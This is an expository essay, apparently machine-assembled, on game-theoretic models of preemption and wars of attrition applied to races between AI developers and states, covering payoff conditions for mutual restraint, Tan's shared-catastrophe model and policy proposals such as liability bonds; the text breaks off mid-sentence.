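# Mutual restraint in technology races: preemption, wars of attrition and frontier AI

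## The two timing games and what restraint means in them

In a timing game, each player decides when to take one decisive step. Economists use such games to study technology adoption, patent races and the exit of firms from shrinking markets. In one family, preemption games, each player does better by going first than second, and the fear of being second pushes each to act early. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole published the classic analysis of these games in 1985. In the other family, wars of attrition, waiting hurts each player, but each prefers that the other give way first. The biologist John Maynard Smith devised that model in the 1970s for contests between animals. In 2025 and 2026, theorists applied both kinds of game to the firms and states competing to build the most advanced AI systems.

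Two rivals can each make a move that nobody can undo, such as deploying a powerful new system or striking the other's facilities. The one who goes first may gain a lead that the other never closes, or may bear the risk and expense while the other waits and profits from the result. If both could move but neither ever does, the outcome is mutual restraint. The question is when two self-interested rivals can maintain it without anyone to enforce their promises.

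### Equilibrium, beliefs and time

A player is anyone who makes a choice in the game, here usually a firm or a state. A strategy is a plan for what the player will do in every situation that could arise, and it may leave some choices to a random draw.

A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing only its own. The textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) offers several interpretations of this, one of which fits restraint closely. In it, the players make a non-binding agreement before the game. Provided each believes the other will keep the agreement, both will keep it if and only if it is a Nash equilibrium.

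Some Nash equilibria depend on threats that a player would not carry out when the time came. A subgame-perfect equilibrium cannot depend on such threats, because its strategies must form an equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points that neither side expects it to reach.

A player that cannot see what its rival has done has to act on beliefs. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, each player's plan is the best one given its beliefs, and those beliefs follow from the rival's strategy by Bayes' rule wherever that rule applies. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a working paper on two firms that develop a dangerous technology, switches to this concept when a firm learns of its rival's halt only after a random delay. A firm that has heard nothing then cannot tell whether its rival is still racing or has halted without the news having arrived.

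Discounting means that a later payoff counts for less. At a discount rate r, one unit received after t years is worth e^(−rt) units now, so at 10 per cent a year a unit ten years away is worth about 0.37. The hazard rate of an event is the chance per unit of time that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. At a constant hazard rate of 10 per cent a year, the average wait is ten years, and the chance of getting through ten years without the event is also about 0.37 because the formula is the same. If a disaster would end all payoffs, a constant hazard of disaster therefore affects a player's calculations exactly as a higher discount rate would.

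### Payoffs from going first, second or never

Most of the theory is built on three payoffs. L (for leader) is what a player gets from going first, F (for follower) is what it gets from going second, and W (for waiting) is what it gets if neither side ever goes. Steg (2015), in *Symmetric Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games*, defines the two-player game in nearly these terms, with a further payoff for when both go at the same instant. L and F include everything after the first move, including the follower's best response to it, so L is already lower if the follower can retaliate or catch up within a year.

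In the simplest version these payoffs stay fixed, so a move next year will be worth as much then as a move today is worth now. Mathematicians call this a quitting game. At each stage every player either continues or quits, and the game ends as soon as anyone quits. *ε-Equilibria in Quitting Games* (Fischer, 2011) sets the payoff from endless play at zero. *Absorption Paths and Equilibria in Quitting Games* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Krasikov and colleagues, 2020) lets that payoff, which corresponds to W, take any value. In this literature "quit" and "stop" can mean any decisive step, but below, "to move" means to take the step that gives an advantage, and "to stop" means to halt one's own development.

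If the rival will never move, a player need only compare L with W. Suppose that W accrues evenly over time. A player who waits t years and then moves gets (1 − e^(−rt))W + e^(−rt)L. This is a weighted average of W and L, so the player should move at once if L is larger and never move if W is larger. If the rival is about to move, the player compares L, the payoff from being first, with F, the payoff from being second. The two comparisons give four cases. The examples assume that a coin toss decides who was first when both sides move at once, so each expects the average of L and F.

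| Payoffs | What follows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L above both F and W | Preemption | L = 10, F = 2, W = 7 |
| L above F, W at least L | Restraint and preemption are both equilibria | L = 10, F = 2, W = 12 |
| F above L, L above W | War of attrition | L = 4, F = 10, W = 1 |
| F above L, W at least L | Waiting forever is an equilibrium | L = 4, F = 10, W = 6 |

**Preemption.** Suppose moving first pays 10, moving second pays 2, and mutual restraint pays 7 each. A player would move even if it trusted its rival completely to hold back, because 10 is more than 7. Both therefore move at once and expect 6 each, less than the 7 they would get from restraint. This is the structure of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off. The loss can be larger if simultaneous moves are damaging, or if players can keep moving earlier to get ahead of each other. It can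 grow until moving first is worth no more than moving second, which economists call rent equalization.

**Restraint or preemption.** If W rises to 12 and the other payoffs stay the same, each player should do whatever they expect the other to do. When the other waits, waiting is worth 12 and moving first is worth 10. When the other moves, moving too is worth 6, because a coin toss decides who is first, and being second is worth 2. Mutual waiting and mutual moving are therefore both self-confirming, and the payoffs alone do not determine which occurs.

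Let p be the chance that the rival moves at once, and suppose that otherwise it never moves. Moving has an expected payoff of 6p + 10(1 − p) and waiting has one of 2p + 12(1 − p), so moving is better once p exceeds one third. If W, the payoff when both wait, were 20 instead of 12, the threshold would be about 71 per cent. A higher W makes waiting worthwhile at higher levels of distrust, but it never removes the bad equilibrium in which both move.

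Much of the argument over AI races is about which of these two situations holds. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a working paper on two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause, cites Katzke and Futerman, and also Young, for the view that the race is a trust dilemma and has been wrongly described as a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that racing itself raises the risk of great-power war and of losing control of the technology. In payoff terms, their claim is that W is at least L. They also conclude that restraint is the only sound course for rational states. This seems to go too far, because as long as L is above F, a state that is sure its rival will race does better to race as well.

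**War of attrition.** With L = 4, F = 10 and W = 1, each player would rather move than have nobody move, since 4 is better than 1, but would much prefer that the other did it. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a player who delays its move for a year while its rival also waits loses about 0.29, but it gains 6 if the rival moves in the meantime. In one equilibrium, a designated player moves at once and the other never does. This is stable but lopsided, and it leaves open how two equal rivals would settle who loses. In the symmetric equilibrium, each side moves at a random date, with a hazard rate (the concession rate) that leaves the other indifferent between moving and waiting.

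**Waiting forever.** If W rises to 6, again with L = 4 and F = 10, a player who moves alone gets 4, while one who waits gets 6 if the rival also waits and 10 if the rival moves. No belief about the rival would make moving worthwhile, and because W is strictly above L, mutual restraint is the only equilibrium.

Restraint can therefore be an equilibrium exactly when W is at least L, whatever F is. F determines how fragile that restraint is. If F is below L, a rumour that the rival is about to move can be enough to start a race, but if F is above L, the same rumour is another reason to wait.

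Real contests seldom stay in one row of the table, because payoffs change over time. *Quick or Persistent?* (Steg and Thijssen 2015) describes two coffee shops that run similar franchises in one town and earn nothing because they undercut each other. Either could pay to switch to a different franchise, and then each would have a market to itself. If the new franchise is only moderately promising, each shop hopes the other will bear the cost of switching, which makes F larger than L. If it is very promising but not big enough for two, each hurries to switch first. Profits in the model fluctuate at random, so the shops can pass from waiting each other out to preempting each other, and they do so in many of the paper's simulation runs. Steg adds that a present advantage from going first need not trigger preemption if the players can expect a good enough payoff from continuing.

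A second simplification is to assume only two players. Every two-player quitting game has at least an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than an arbitrarily small amount by deviating. *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration* (Simon, Solan and Tomkowicz, 2026) proves the same for three players who act in discrete stages, even when payoffs vary with time and chance. For four or more players, it proves this only when the information that reaches everyone over time is rich enough for them to coordinate by using it as a shared source of randomness. In continuous time, even a three-player game with constant payoffs may have no approximate equilibrium. Results for two rivals therefore do not automatically apply to a race among several laboratories.

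### Waiting to move and waiting to stop

The phrase "restraint as a war of attrition" can describe two quite different situations, and they have opposite consequences for safety.

In one of the two games, restraint means waiting for the other side to move first. *A Reverse War of Attrition* (Stańczak and Struski, 2026) gives a commercial example. Two retailers hold old stock whose replacement cost has risen, and each delays raising its price because whoever raises it first loses customers to the other. Waiting drains both sides in the classic war of attrition, but here it earns each of them a margin. The waiting ends because the stock runs down, and the last retailer to raise its price is left with empty shelves and annoyed customers. Neither side takes the dangerous or costly step as long as both hold out. But unless W is at least L, holding out is temporary, and nobody knows in advance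 how long it will last.

In the other situation both sides are already racing, and each waits for the other to stop. Fudenberg and Koh begin with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and Hassabis said he thought so. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firm that stops first freezes its own technology, while its rival keeps improving until it learns of the halt. Each firm would therefore like to stop second, and this war of attrition delays restraint while the technology advances and the hazard of disaster continues.

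The four cases still apply if "stop" replaces "move", but their meaning reverses. The payoff when neither side ever goes is now the payoff from racing forever. The condition that supported restraint was that going first is worth no more than never going. It now supports the race, because racing forever is an equilibrium if stopping first is worth no more than racing on. Anything that makes waiting easier to bear can therefore prolong either restraint or a race. Wealthy investors, for example, would help two cautious firms keep holding back, but would also help two racing firms keep racing. To avoid confusion, L, F and W will refer only to moves.

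Recent theorists of AI races mostly model rivals who are waiting to stop. Fudenberg and Koh do this, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* is similar, since restraint there means that a state pauses development. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), also a working paper, is an exception. Its decisive step is the deployment of artificial general intelligence, and its analysis depends on comparing L with F. Restraint in that model means not deploying, and the danger is that a rival will deploy first.

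## How a gain from moving first destroys waiting

In many races, moving later is worth more because the technology improves or gets cheaper. Both rivals then have a reason to wait, but the advantage of moving first can lead them to move early anyway. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) showed how this happens when two firms can each adopt a new technology once, at a cost that falls over time. The first firm to adopt earns extra profit until its rival follows, and the rival may lose business while it waits.

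L and F therefore depend on t, the date of the first move. Both are already discounted to the day the game begins.

### From the best date to the earliest one

Suppose that L(t) = 10t − t², with t in years, that F is always 9, and that each firm gets nothing if neither ever moves. Going first is worth nothing at the start, 9 after one year, 16 after two, 21 after three and 24 after four. Its value peaks at 25 after five years and then falls.

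A leader with no rival to fear would wait until year 5 and earn 25. But if firm B knows that firm A plans to do this, B can earn almost 25 by moving a day earlier, rather than the 9 it would get by letting A go first. A expects this, so it plans to move a day before B, which gives B the same reason to move a day before A. Going first still earns 21 against 9 at year 3, and 16 against 9 at year 2, so neither firm can safely wait until then either. The planned dates stop moving earlier at year 1, where L(1) = 10 − 1 = 9, the same as F, because before that a firm would rather be second.

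One firm therefore moves at year 1, and each expects 9. This is called rent equalization, where the rent is the leader's extra profit. The leader's extra 16 is lost, and neither the follower nor anyone else gets it. Together the firms now have 18 instead of the 34 they would have had if the leader had waited until year 5, although neither has made a mistake.

The first move comes when L, the value of going first, catches up with F, the value of going second, no matter how high L would have risen later. Nobody would move before year 2 if F were 16, while someone would move immediately if F were zero, because L also starts at zero. Fudenberg and Tirole found that L and F are exactly equal at the first move when there are two firms, but not in general when there are more.

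### Two moves at the same instant

This argument has a gap. At year 1 a firm gets 9 whether it goes first or second, and L is rising, so it would like to wait a little longer. It moves only if its rival would otherwise move immediately afterwards. But in continuous time no moment comes immediately after year 1, because there is always another moment between year 1 and any later one. The firms also can't both plan to move at exactly year 1, because both would pay the high early price and neither would have a lead. Each would get a collision payoff M, say 2.

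Random timing does not solve the problem. Suppose B moves with hazard rate h. If A waits a moment longer, it gains from the rise in L at a rate of 10 − 2t a year, but the risk of falling from L to F creates an expected loss of h(L − F) a year. A is indifferent when h = (10 − 2t)/(L − F). Just after year 1, L − F is close to zero, so h must be very large. It is about 100 a year at t = 1.01 and grows without limit as t approaches 1. B would then have to move at year 1 with certainty, and so would A, which brings back the collision.

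Fudenberg and Tirole's solution was to treat each instant as if it contained an endless series of rounds. In every round each firm moves with probability α, and the rounds continue until at least one has moved. Steg (2016), in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, gives the equilibrium probability as α = (L − F)/(L − M). If nobody has moved by year 2, this is 7/14, or one half. A collision, a move by A alone and a move by B alone are then equally likely, so each firm expects (2 + 16 + 9)/3 = 9. This is the same as a follower gets, so the risk of colliding cancels the whole gain from going first. At year 1, α is zero, so there is no risk of a collision, and each firm has an even chance of being the leader.

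Steg provides independent support for this device by showing that if firms can move only on separate dates, such as once a day, the game has exactly one symmetric equilibrium, and its outcome approaches Fudenberg and Tirole's as the dates get closer together. Riedel and Steg later extended the device to payoffs that fluctuate at random. Steg explains that it must ensure that the players cannot all keep waiting, but without making them all move at once.

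### How much restraint has to be worth

So far W, the payoff if neither side ever moves, has been zero. If W is instead 20, again counted from the start of the game, each firm would much prefer that payoff to the 9 it gets from preemption. Restraint might then seem likely to hold, at least for the first few years, while going first is worth less than 20.

Waiting breaks down, and a procedure in Steg's work on symmetric games shows why. It applies when the players are in the same position and moving at the same time is never better than moving first or second. Neither player can then expect more than the best it could get if every move earned only the smaller of L, the payoff from moving first, and F, the payoff from moving second. Preemption is unavoidable whenever L is above that limit. The limit starts at 20, which each firm could get if both held out forever. But L rises above 20 after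 about 2.8 years, so waiting must end by then. The firms can't reach the 20, and the limit drops to 9. L rises above 9 at year 1, when the first move comes.

Restraint survives only if W is at least 25, the highest value L will ever reach, even if that peak is years away. This replaces the condition for fixed payoffs, which was that W be at least L. A single future period in which going first beats restraint can bring the race forward to the present. Anything that lowers the peak, such as a risk of disaster that the first mover would share, makes restraint easier to sustain.

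Fudenberg and Tirole similarly found that both firms can wait and adopt together at a late date if the gain from preemption is small enough. Steg (2016), in *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty*, plots their model with two sets of numbers, one where the gain is small enough for this and one where it is too large. The cost of the technology starts at 1 and falls by about 8 per cent a year, the discount rate is 2 per cent, and a firm earns nothing while only its rival has the technology. The profits below are Steg's, and the dates and payoffs follow from them.

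| | Large gain from going first | Small gain from going first |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit before anyone adopts | 0 | 0.006 |
| Yearly profit of a sole adopter | 0.030 | 0.022 |
| Yearly profit of each firm once both adopt | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Leader's best date without fear of a rival | Year 15.0, worth 0.358 | Year 22.9, worth 0.410 |
| Best date for adopting together | Year 26.5, worth 0.283 each | Year 35.2, worth 0.419 each |
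| First adoption under preemption | Year 7.2, worth 0.283 each | Year 13.1, worth 0.352 each |

In the first case, a plan to adopt together in year 26.5 would fail because either firm could get 0.358 by adopting alone in year 15. Preemption then brings the first adoption forward to year 7.2, when the technology costs almost twice as much as in year 15. In the second case, adopting together is worth 0.419, slightly more than the 0.410 a leader could get at its best date, so neither firm gains by adopting first.

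In the second case, the firms earn something from the old technology, and a sole adopter earns less from the new one than in the first case. Both changes reduce the temptation to go first. Preemption is still an equilibrium, so each firm must still expect the other to wait. According to Hendricks (1992), in *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole gave several arguments that late joint adoption is the more reasonable outcome. Even then, both firms eventually adopt after a long delay.

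### Dates that nobody can change

Four years before Fudenberg and Tirole, Jennifer Reinganum reached a different result with nearly the same profits and costs. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe 2002) describes her 1981 model, in which both firms choose their adoption dates at the outset and cannot change them. One adopts early and the other late. The early one earns more, and competition to move first does not erase its advantage.

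The first column of the table shows why. Suppose A has committed to adopting in year 15 and B in year 26.5. A expects 0.358 and B expects 0.283. If B switched to a date just before year 15, A would still adopt in year 15, so B would have the market to itself for only a moment. B would get about 0.222, less than it gets by waiting. In Fudenberg and Tirole's game, by contrast, A would see that B had gone first and would put off its own adoption until year 26.5. Going first would then be worthwhile for B because it would have the technology to itself for more than eleven years.

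Commitment therefore works here by preventing a firm from changing its plan after its rival has moved. Hoppe points out that this is equivalent to assuming that a firm never learns that its rival has adopted. Hendricks reports that other authors found the assumption unreasonable, because firms can see a rival adopt and will want to respond. An agreement on dates would have the same effect only if each side kept to its date even after the other had broken the agreement. Commitment slows the race but still leaves one firm ahead of the other.

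### When the value of winning is uncertain

Uncertainty gives a firm another reason to wait. Suppose a project costs 60 and is worth 70 today, and next year it will be worth either 100 or 40, with equal probability. Investing now earns 10. Waiting earns 20 on average, because the firm gains 40 if the value rises and can drop the project if it falls. Economists call the benefit of keeping the choice open an option value. A rival threatens that value because it may take the project before next year.

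In 2002 the economist Helen Weeds applied this to two firms that can each start research towards the same patent. The patent's value fluctuates randomly, and research succeeds at a random date, so the firm that starts first does not always win. Her model has two possible outcomes. In one, the firms preempt each other, and the first starts sooner than it would if it had no rival. In the other, each holds back because it expects that starting would set off a patent race. They then start together, and only once the patent is worth more than a lone firm would require, because each has just an even chance of winning it.

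As before, joint delay can last if a head start is never worth more than waiting for the best joint date. When research is slow, a short head start seldom decides who gets the patent, and the rival can join the race before it is over. When success is likely to come quickly, a head start nearly secures the patent, so preemption ends the delay. Uncertainty about the patent's value favours waiting but does not guarantee it.

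The strength of this effect varies across other models of random markets. In *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments*, two firms build capacity in a growing market, and if demand is volatile enough, the only equilibrium is for both to invest together at the socially best date. By contrast, *Networks, options and preemptions* finds that greater uncertainty can lead the first firm to adopt earlier, but also that the possibility of preemption can delay the first adoption by making simultaneous adoption more likely.

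### What people do in experiments

Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (*Preemption Games*, 2010) tested the basic prediction in a laboratory with 72 undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Cruz. The 2008 working-paper version describes the design in detail. Each subject watched the value of an investment move up or down by 3 per cent five times a second, with a slight upward tendency. At every step, the opportunity had a small chance of vanishing. It lasted about half a minute on average in one version of the experiment and a little over a minute in the other.

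Each subject had a private cost between 50 and 80 and could invest once the value was above it. Subjects played alone for 10 rounds, then in randomly chosen groups of three for the next 25. The first in a group to invest received the value minus their cost, and the other two received nothing. In theory, a subject with a cost of 60 should wait for a value of 90 or 108 when alone, depending on the version, but should invest at about 67 or less when facing two rivals.

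When subjects played alone, the median value at which they invested was about 80 in one version and 87 in the other. With rivals, it was 66 or 67 in both. The subject with the lowest cost invested first about 80 per cent of the time. Subjects playing alone tended to invest too early, so competition had a smaller effect than the theory predicts, but the effect was still large and grew with practice. In the rounds with rivals, subjects at first waited for a profit of about 7 or 8 points, then lowered that target by 0.1 to 0.2 points a round.

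This is good evidence that people give up the value of waiting when a rival may get in first. It shows little about whether they could have maintained mutual restraint, because a subject in the experiment who held back forever earned nothing, the same as one who came second.

The effect can also be hard to detect in real markets. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption: The Case of MRI* uses the dates when US hospitals adopted magnetic resonance imaging to estimate their profits and costs. Competition substantially changed both adoption dates and profits, but most of the change came from hospitals taking business from one another, and less came from preemption.

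An experiment by McKelvey and Palfrey, which Hendricks discusses, gave people more reason to hold back. In their centipede game, two players take turns, and a pot of money grows each time one of them passes. Either can end the game by taking the larger share. If both are selfish and certain that the other is too, the first player should take the money on the first turn, by the same reasoning that brought the move forward from year 5 to year 1. The first player did so in only 37 of 662 games. McKelvey and Palfrey could explain the results well by assuming that subjects saw a small chance that their opponent was an altruist who would never take the money first.

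Hendricks shows that a similar doubt can make firms delay again. In his model, some firms are innovators, which can adopt first, and others are imitators, which can only copy. Each firm knows its own type but not its rival's. If the rival has not moved by the end of year 1, it looks more likely to be an imitator, so waiting looks safer. An innovator therefore gains by behaving like an imitator for a while. In equilibrium, no innovator moves before a certain date, and after that each moves at a random time.

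The length of the delay depends on both the payoffs and the doubt. In the example where L peaks at 25 and F stays at 9, a 10 per cent chance that the rival is an imitator postpones the earliest move only from year 1 to about year 1.2, and raises an innovator's expected payoff from 9 to 10.6. The delay is much longer if F rises almost as fast as L, because a firm then loses little by being second. If L rises by 10 a year and F by 8 from the point where they cross, a 1 per cent doubt rules out any move for the first 40 per cent of the time between that point and the leader's best date. But the doubt must be about whether the rival can move first at all, so it offers little protection when both firms have already shown that they can.

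## Whether a shared catastrophe deters the first mover

If deploying a powerful AI system could cause a disaster that hits everyone, including the first mover, then a worse disaster lowers L, the payoff from going first. The finance scholar David Tan argues that this does not make restraint easier. In his *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (drafted December 2025, revised May 2026), two states compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the size of the disaster has no effect on when they deploy it. Other theorists reach nearly the opposite conclusion from simpler models, in which each state chooses once between racing and pausing.

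### How the cost of the disaster cancels

In Tan's model, a deployed system is safe with probability π, and a safe system is worth V. The leader pays I to deploy it. The follower pays nothing and receives a share S of the value, which Tan expects to be close to zero. An unsafe system costs each side D. The payoffs are therefore:

L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

F = SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines. It drops out when a player compares going first with going second, and the two are equal at what Tan calls the preemption threshold:

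V_P = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

Once V is above this level, each player would rather be first than second, however large D is. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. It holds even if the two sides would suffer unequally. A state that would lose 1,000 and one that would lose 10 can both leave their loss out of the comparison, as long as each would suffer it no matter which side deployed.

The survival threshold is the value above which the leader expects to gain from deploying at all:

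V_S = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

If S = 0, π = 0.5, I = 10 and D = 100, the preemption threshold is 20 and the survival threshold is 120. Tan calls the range between them the suicide region, where each side would rather deploy than let the other deploy first, even though deploying has a negative expected payoff. Doubling D to 200 would raise the survival threshold to 220 but leave the preemption threshold at 20.

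The region does widen as D grows, as Tan claims, but his algebra contains two slips. The width is V_S − V_P, which grows by (1 − π)/((1 − S)π) for each extra unit of D. Proposition 3 uses V_P − V_S, which falls by that amount, but gives its derivative as positive. Proposition 2 makes the region's existence depend on V, which appears in neither threshold. For S below one half, the correct condition is D > IS/((1 − 2S)(1 − π)), so with S = 0 the region exists whenever D is positive. With S = 0, the printed condition is instead the condition for deployment to lose money at a particular V. At V = 50, deployment loses money if D is above 30.

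Neither slip changes the main result. The widening occurs because a larger D turns deployments that would have been worthwhile into losing ones. It doesn't make anyone deploy at a value where they would previously have held back. The disaster's severity cancels out, but its probability still affects the preemption threshold, because the leader wins the prize only if the system is safe. If π fell from 0.5 to 0.25, the threshold would double to 40.

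### If neither side deploys

At V = 50, the leader in this example expects −35 and the follower −50, so each side would rather go first than second. But if neither deploys, both get 0. In the earlier notation, W > L > F, so restraint and preemption are both equilibria. A player who expects its rival to hold back compares −35 with 0, a comparison that includes the full loss from disaster.

Tan's comparison of the AGI race with nuclear deterrence gives different results for the two because the players expect different things of their rivals. In the nuclear case, he argues that a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive, and he derives a threshold for striking of (I + (1 − π)D)/π. With the numbers above, that is 120, the same as the survival threshold for AGI. The formulas agree because Tan gives a nuclear power that waits a payoff of zero, on the grounds that the threat of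 retaliation keeps the peace. He gives a state that waits in the AGI race the payoff of a follower.

Tan defends his choice by saying that the race is already under way, so that the rival's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". It is possible to work out how sure of this a player would have to be. Suppose again that the rival either deploys at once or never does, and that a coin toss decides who was first if both deploy. With V = 50 and the other numbers unchanged, the results are:

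| Cost of disaster, D | L | F | Deploying is better if the chance that the rival deploys is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −10 | −25 | 57% |
| 100 | −35 | −50 | 82% |
| 200 | −85 | −100 | 92% |
| 1,000 | −485 | −500 | 98% |

The gap between L and F is 15 in every row, which is the cancellation effect. The last column still rises because a player with any doubt that its rival will deploy might cause a disaster that would not otherwise happen. D is irrelevant only to a player who is certain that the rival will deploy.

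As evidence for his model, Tan points out that the United States and China sped up their AI work in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of catastrophe. But both governments would have done the same if they had thought that D was small, or that V was already above the survival threshold. The evidence is also about development, while the model is about deployment, and a state can build increasingly powerful systems to have the option of deploying them but still not do so.

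There is a better argument for Tan's conclusion than the one he gives, which compares payoffs only at a single moment. Restraint breaks down today if everyone can foresee a date when going first will be better than restraint. In Tan's model π rises with the time spent on safety research, so such a date can come even if V never changes, which makes it harder to believe that a rival will wait forever. With V fixed at 50, deployment becomes worthwhile for the leader once π passes about 73 per cent. As in the adoption race, the fear of being second would bring the planned date forward until L equalled F, which happens at π = 20 per cent. One side would then deploy a system with an 80 per cent chance of causing disaster, and both would have an expected payoff of −80. Both would have done better by waiting until π was 90 per cent, when the leader's expected payoff would have been 25 and the follower's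 −10.

This argument also has a weakness, because it holds only if a player who steps aside faces the same risk as one who deploys now. A leader with no close rival has good reason to keep testing. If stepping aside at π = 0.5 would let the rival wait until π = 0.8, the player who stepped aside would expect −20, compared with −35 from deploying immediately. Stepping aside is better whenever the rival would wait until π is above 0.65. D no longer cancels out in this case, because stepping aside changes the probability of the disaster. Tan accepts something close to this when he writes that a leader who could verify that its rival was far behind would put safety first.

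### Believing oneself the safer developer

The cancellation also fails if a player thinks that it would deploy more safely than its rival, and in this case a larger D speeds up the race. Call the player's own chance of a safe system π₁ and the rival's π₂. With S = 0, going first instead of second is worth

L − F = π₁V − I + D(π₁ − π₂)

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. If a player puts its own chance at 50 per cent and its rival's at 45, its preemption threshold falls from 20 to 10. If it puts the rival's chance at 40 per cent, the threshold falls to zero, so it would deploy a system of any value rather than come second. The players who worry most about catastrophe and trust their rivals least then have the strongest reason to hurry.

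Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have each presented their company as a safeguard against less responsible developers. If two rivals each believe they are the safer one, at least one of them is speeding up for a mistaken reason. But the premium measures only the benefit of beating a rival who would otherwise deploy. With V = 50 and D = 100, the supposedly safer developer still expects −35 from deploying, and would still prefer that nobody did. If it puts its rival's chance of a safe system at 40 per cent, it should deploy once it thinks the rival is more than 74 per cent likely to deploy, down from 82 per cent.

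Tan also doubts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, would slow the race unless it led to new rules. If the accident only raised both sides' estimates of D, the preemption threshold would not change and the saviour premium would grow. This seems too pessimistic, because an accident would probably also lower both sides' estimates of π, which raises the threshold, and make each side less willing to deploy on a mere suspicion about the other.

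### Making the first mover pay or share

Tan argues that voluntary pauses would fail because they leave the payoffs unchanged, and he proposes two ways of changing them. One is to make the leader liable for an unsafe deployment by requiring it to put up capital in advance, through a catastrophe bond or an escrow account, which it would lose if the system was unsafe. With a penalty K and S = 0, the preemption threshold becomes (I + (1 − π)K)/π.

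A planner who counted both sides' losses would deploy only above (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π, which is 220 in the example. A penalty of 2D, or 200, raises the preemption threshold to the same level. Under Tan's original definition, the suicide region stays open, contrary to his conclusion, because the penalty also raises the leader's survival threshold from 120 to 320. At V = 220 the leader expects −50, the same as the follower, so a state that expects its rival to deploy has no reason to prefer holding back. The penalty usefully delays deployment until the two sides' combined gains cover their combined losses, but the leader still deploys at a loss to itself.

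Tan acknowledges that nobody could post a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin. He thinks liability would work best for severe accidents that society would survive, and that even a partial penalty would help. Under his formula, the leader pays the penalty only if the system proves unsafe, but his text describes a stricter rule in which the leader forfeits the deposit for deploying without a safety certificate, whatever happens next. If the penalty were certain, it could be half as large in the example, 100 instead of 200. Either way, someone must be able to collect it from a state.

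His other proposal is to give the follower a larger share of the prize. It draws on the windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. Under the clause, developers promise in advance to share exceptional profits from AI. In the example, closing the region requires a share of 5/11, or about 45 per cent, which puts the preemption and survival thresholds both at 220. A quarter of the prize raises the preemption threshold only from 20 to 40. If the sides split the prize equally, the follower gets as much as the leader without bearing the cost of deployment, so preemption gives way to a war of attrition in which each side waits for the other to deploy.

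Prize-sharing depends on the winner keeping its promise after it has won. Tan sets S near zero because he expects the first state with AGI to dominate every other, and a state that powerful could refuse to share. A follower who foresees this will act as though S were still zero. Prize-sharing looks more plausible between companies under the same courts than between the two sovereign states in the model.

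### When the cost is high enough for both to pause

*Ninguém freia sozinho* ("Nobody brakes alone", 2026), a column in the Brazilian business magazine *Exame*, describes the race between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma. A company that slows down by itself loses customers, staff and capital, perhaps permanently. On this account, accelerating is its best choice whatever the others do, and however strongly its executives believe in the risks. The claim about executives' beliefs holds only if the company doesn't expect to suffer much from those risks itself. If it does, a large enough danger makes racing alone worse for it than joint restraint.

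The game is then a stag hunt, which Babic and Wong (2026) use to describe relations between the United States and China. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. It is an equilibrium for both to hunt the stag or for both to hunt rabbits, but both hunters prefer the stag. Writers on international security often call this a trust dilemma, because each side would hold back if it were sure enough that the other would too.

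The one-shot models differ mainly in the condition that changes one game into the other. In RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon compare the harm from misalignment (an AGI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) with the advantage of being first. According to Tan's summary, mutual restraint is a stable equilibrium when the harm exceeds the advantage. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring the most growth. Root finds that adding existential risks that accumulate over time could create the conditions for cooperation.

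Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that each state should prefer a world without superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field) to one in which it alone has it. They start from the assumption, made by advocates of a race, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. But a system that could defeat any army would also threaten its owner if it escaped control. Even under control, it would give the few people running it enormous power over their own country, and the prospect of it might provoke an attack. Even a slight preference for a world without superintelligence is enough to make joint restraint an equilibrium.

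They add that a state needs only limited confidence in its rival, because joint racing is so much worse than joint restraint. Their payoff table seems to support this, but two of its entries appear to be swapped. As printed, restraint is best whatever the rival does, so the game would not be a trust dilemma. With the entries corrected, the payoffs are 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for joint racing and 0 for restraint alone. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is at least a one in nine chance that its rival will.

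In another of the paper's examples, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will go ahead, which it considers just as bad as losing control. Katzke and Futerman accept that in this case a state concerned with its own survival would go ahead. With the other assumptions unchanged, the United States would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too. The trust required depends on both how bad the race is and how bad it is to be left behind, and the paper's two examples make very different assumptions about the latter.

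*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* gives exact thresholds. A state that wins safely gets 1 and one that loses safely gets 1 − A, where A is the winner's advantage. Loss of control costs both states C. A winner that paused for safety always keeps control, while one that raced keeps control with probability s, which the paper sets at 0.85. In return, racing improves a state's chance of winning by an amount that depends on B = (1 − s)/σ, where σ measures uncertainty about the technology. If h is the state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and its rival pauses, the state should pause too when

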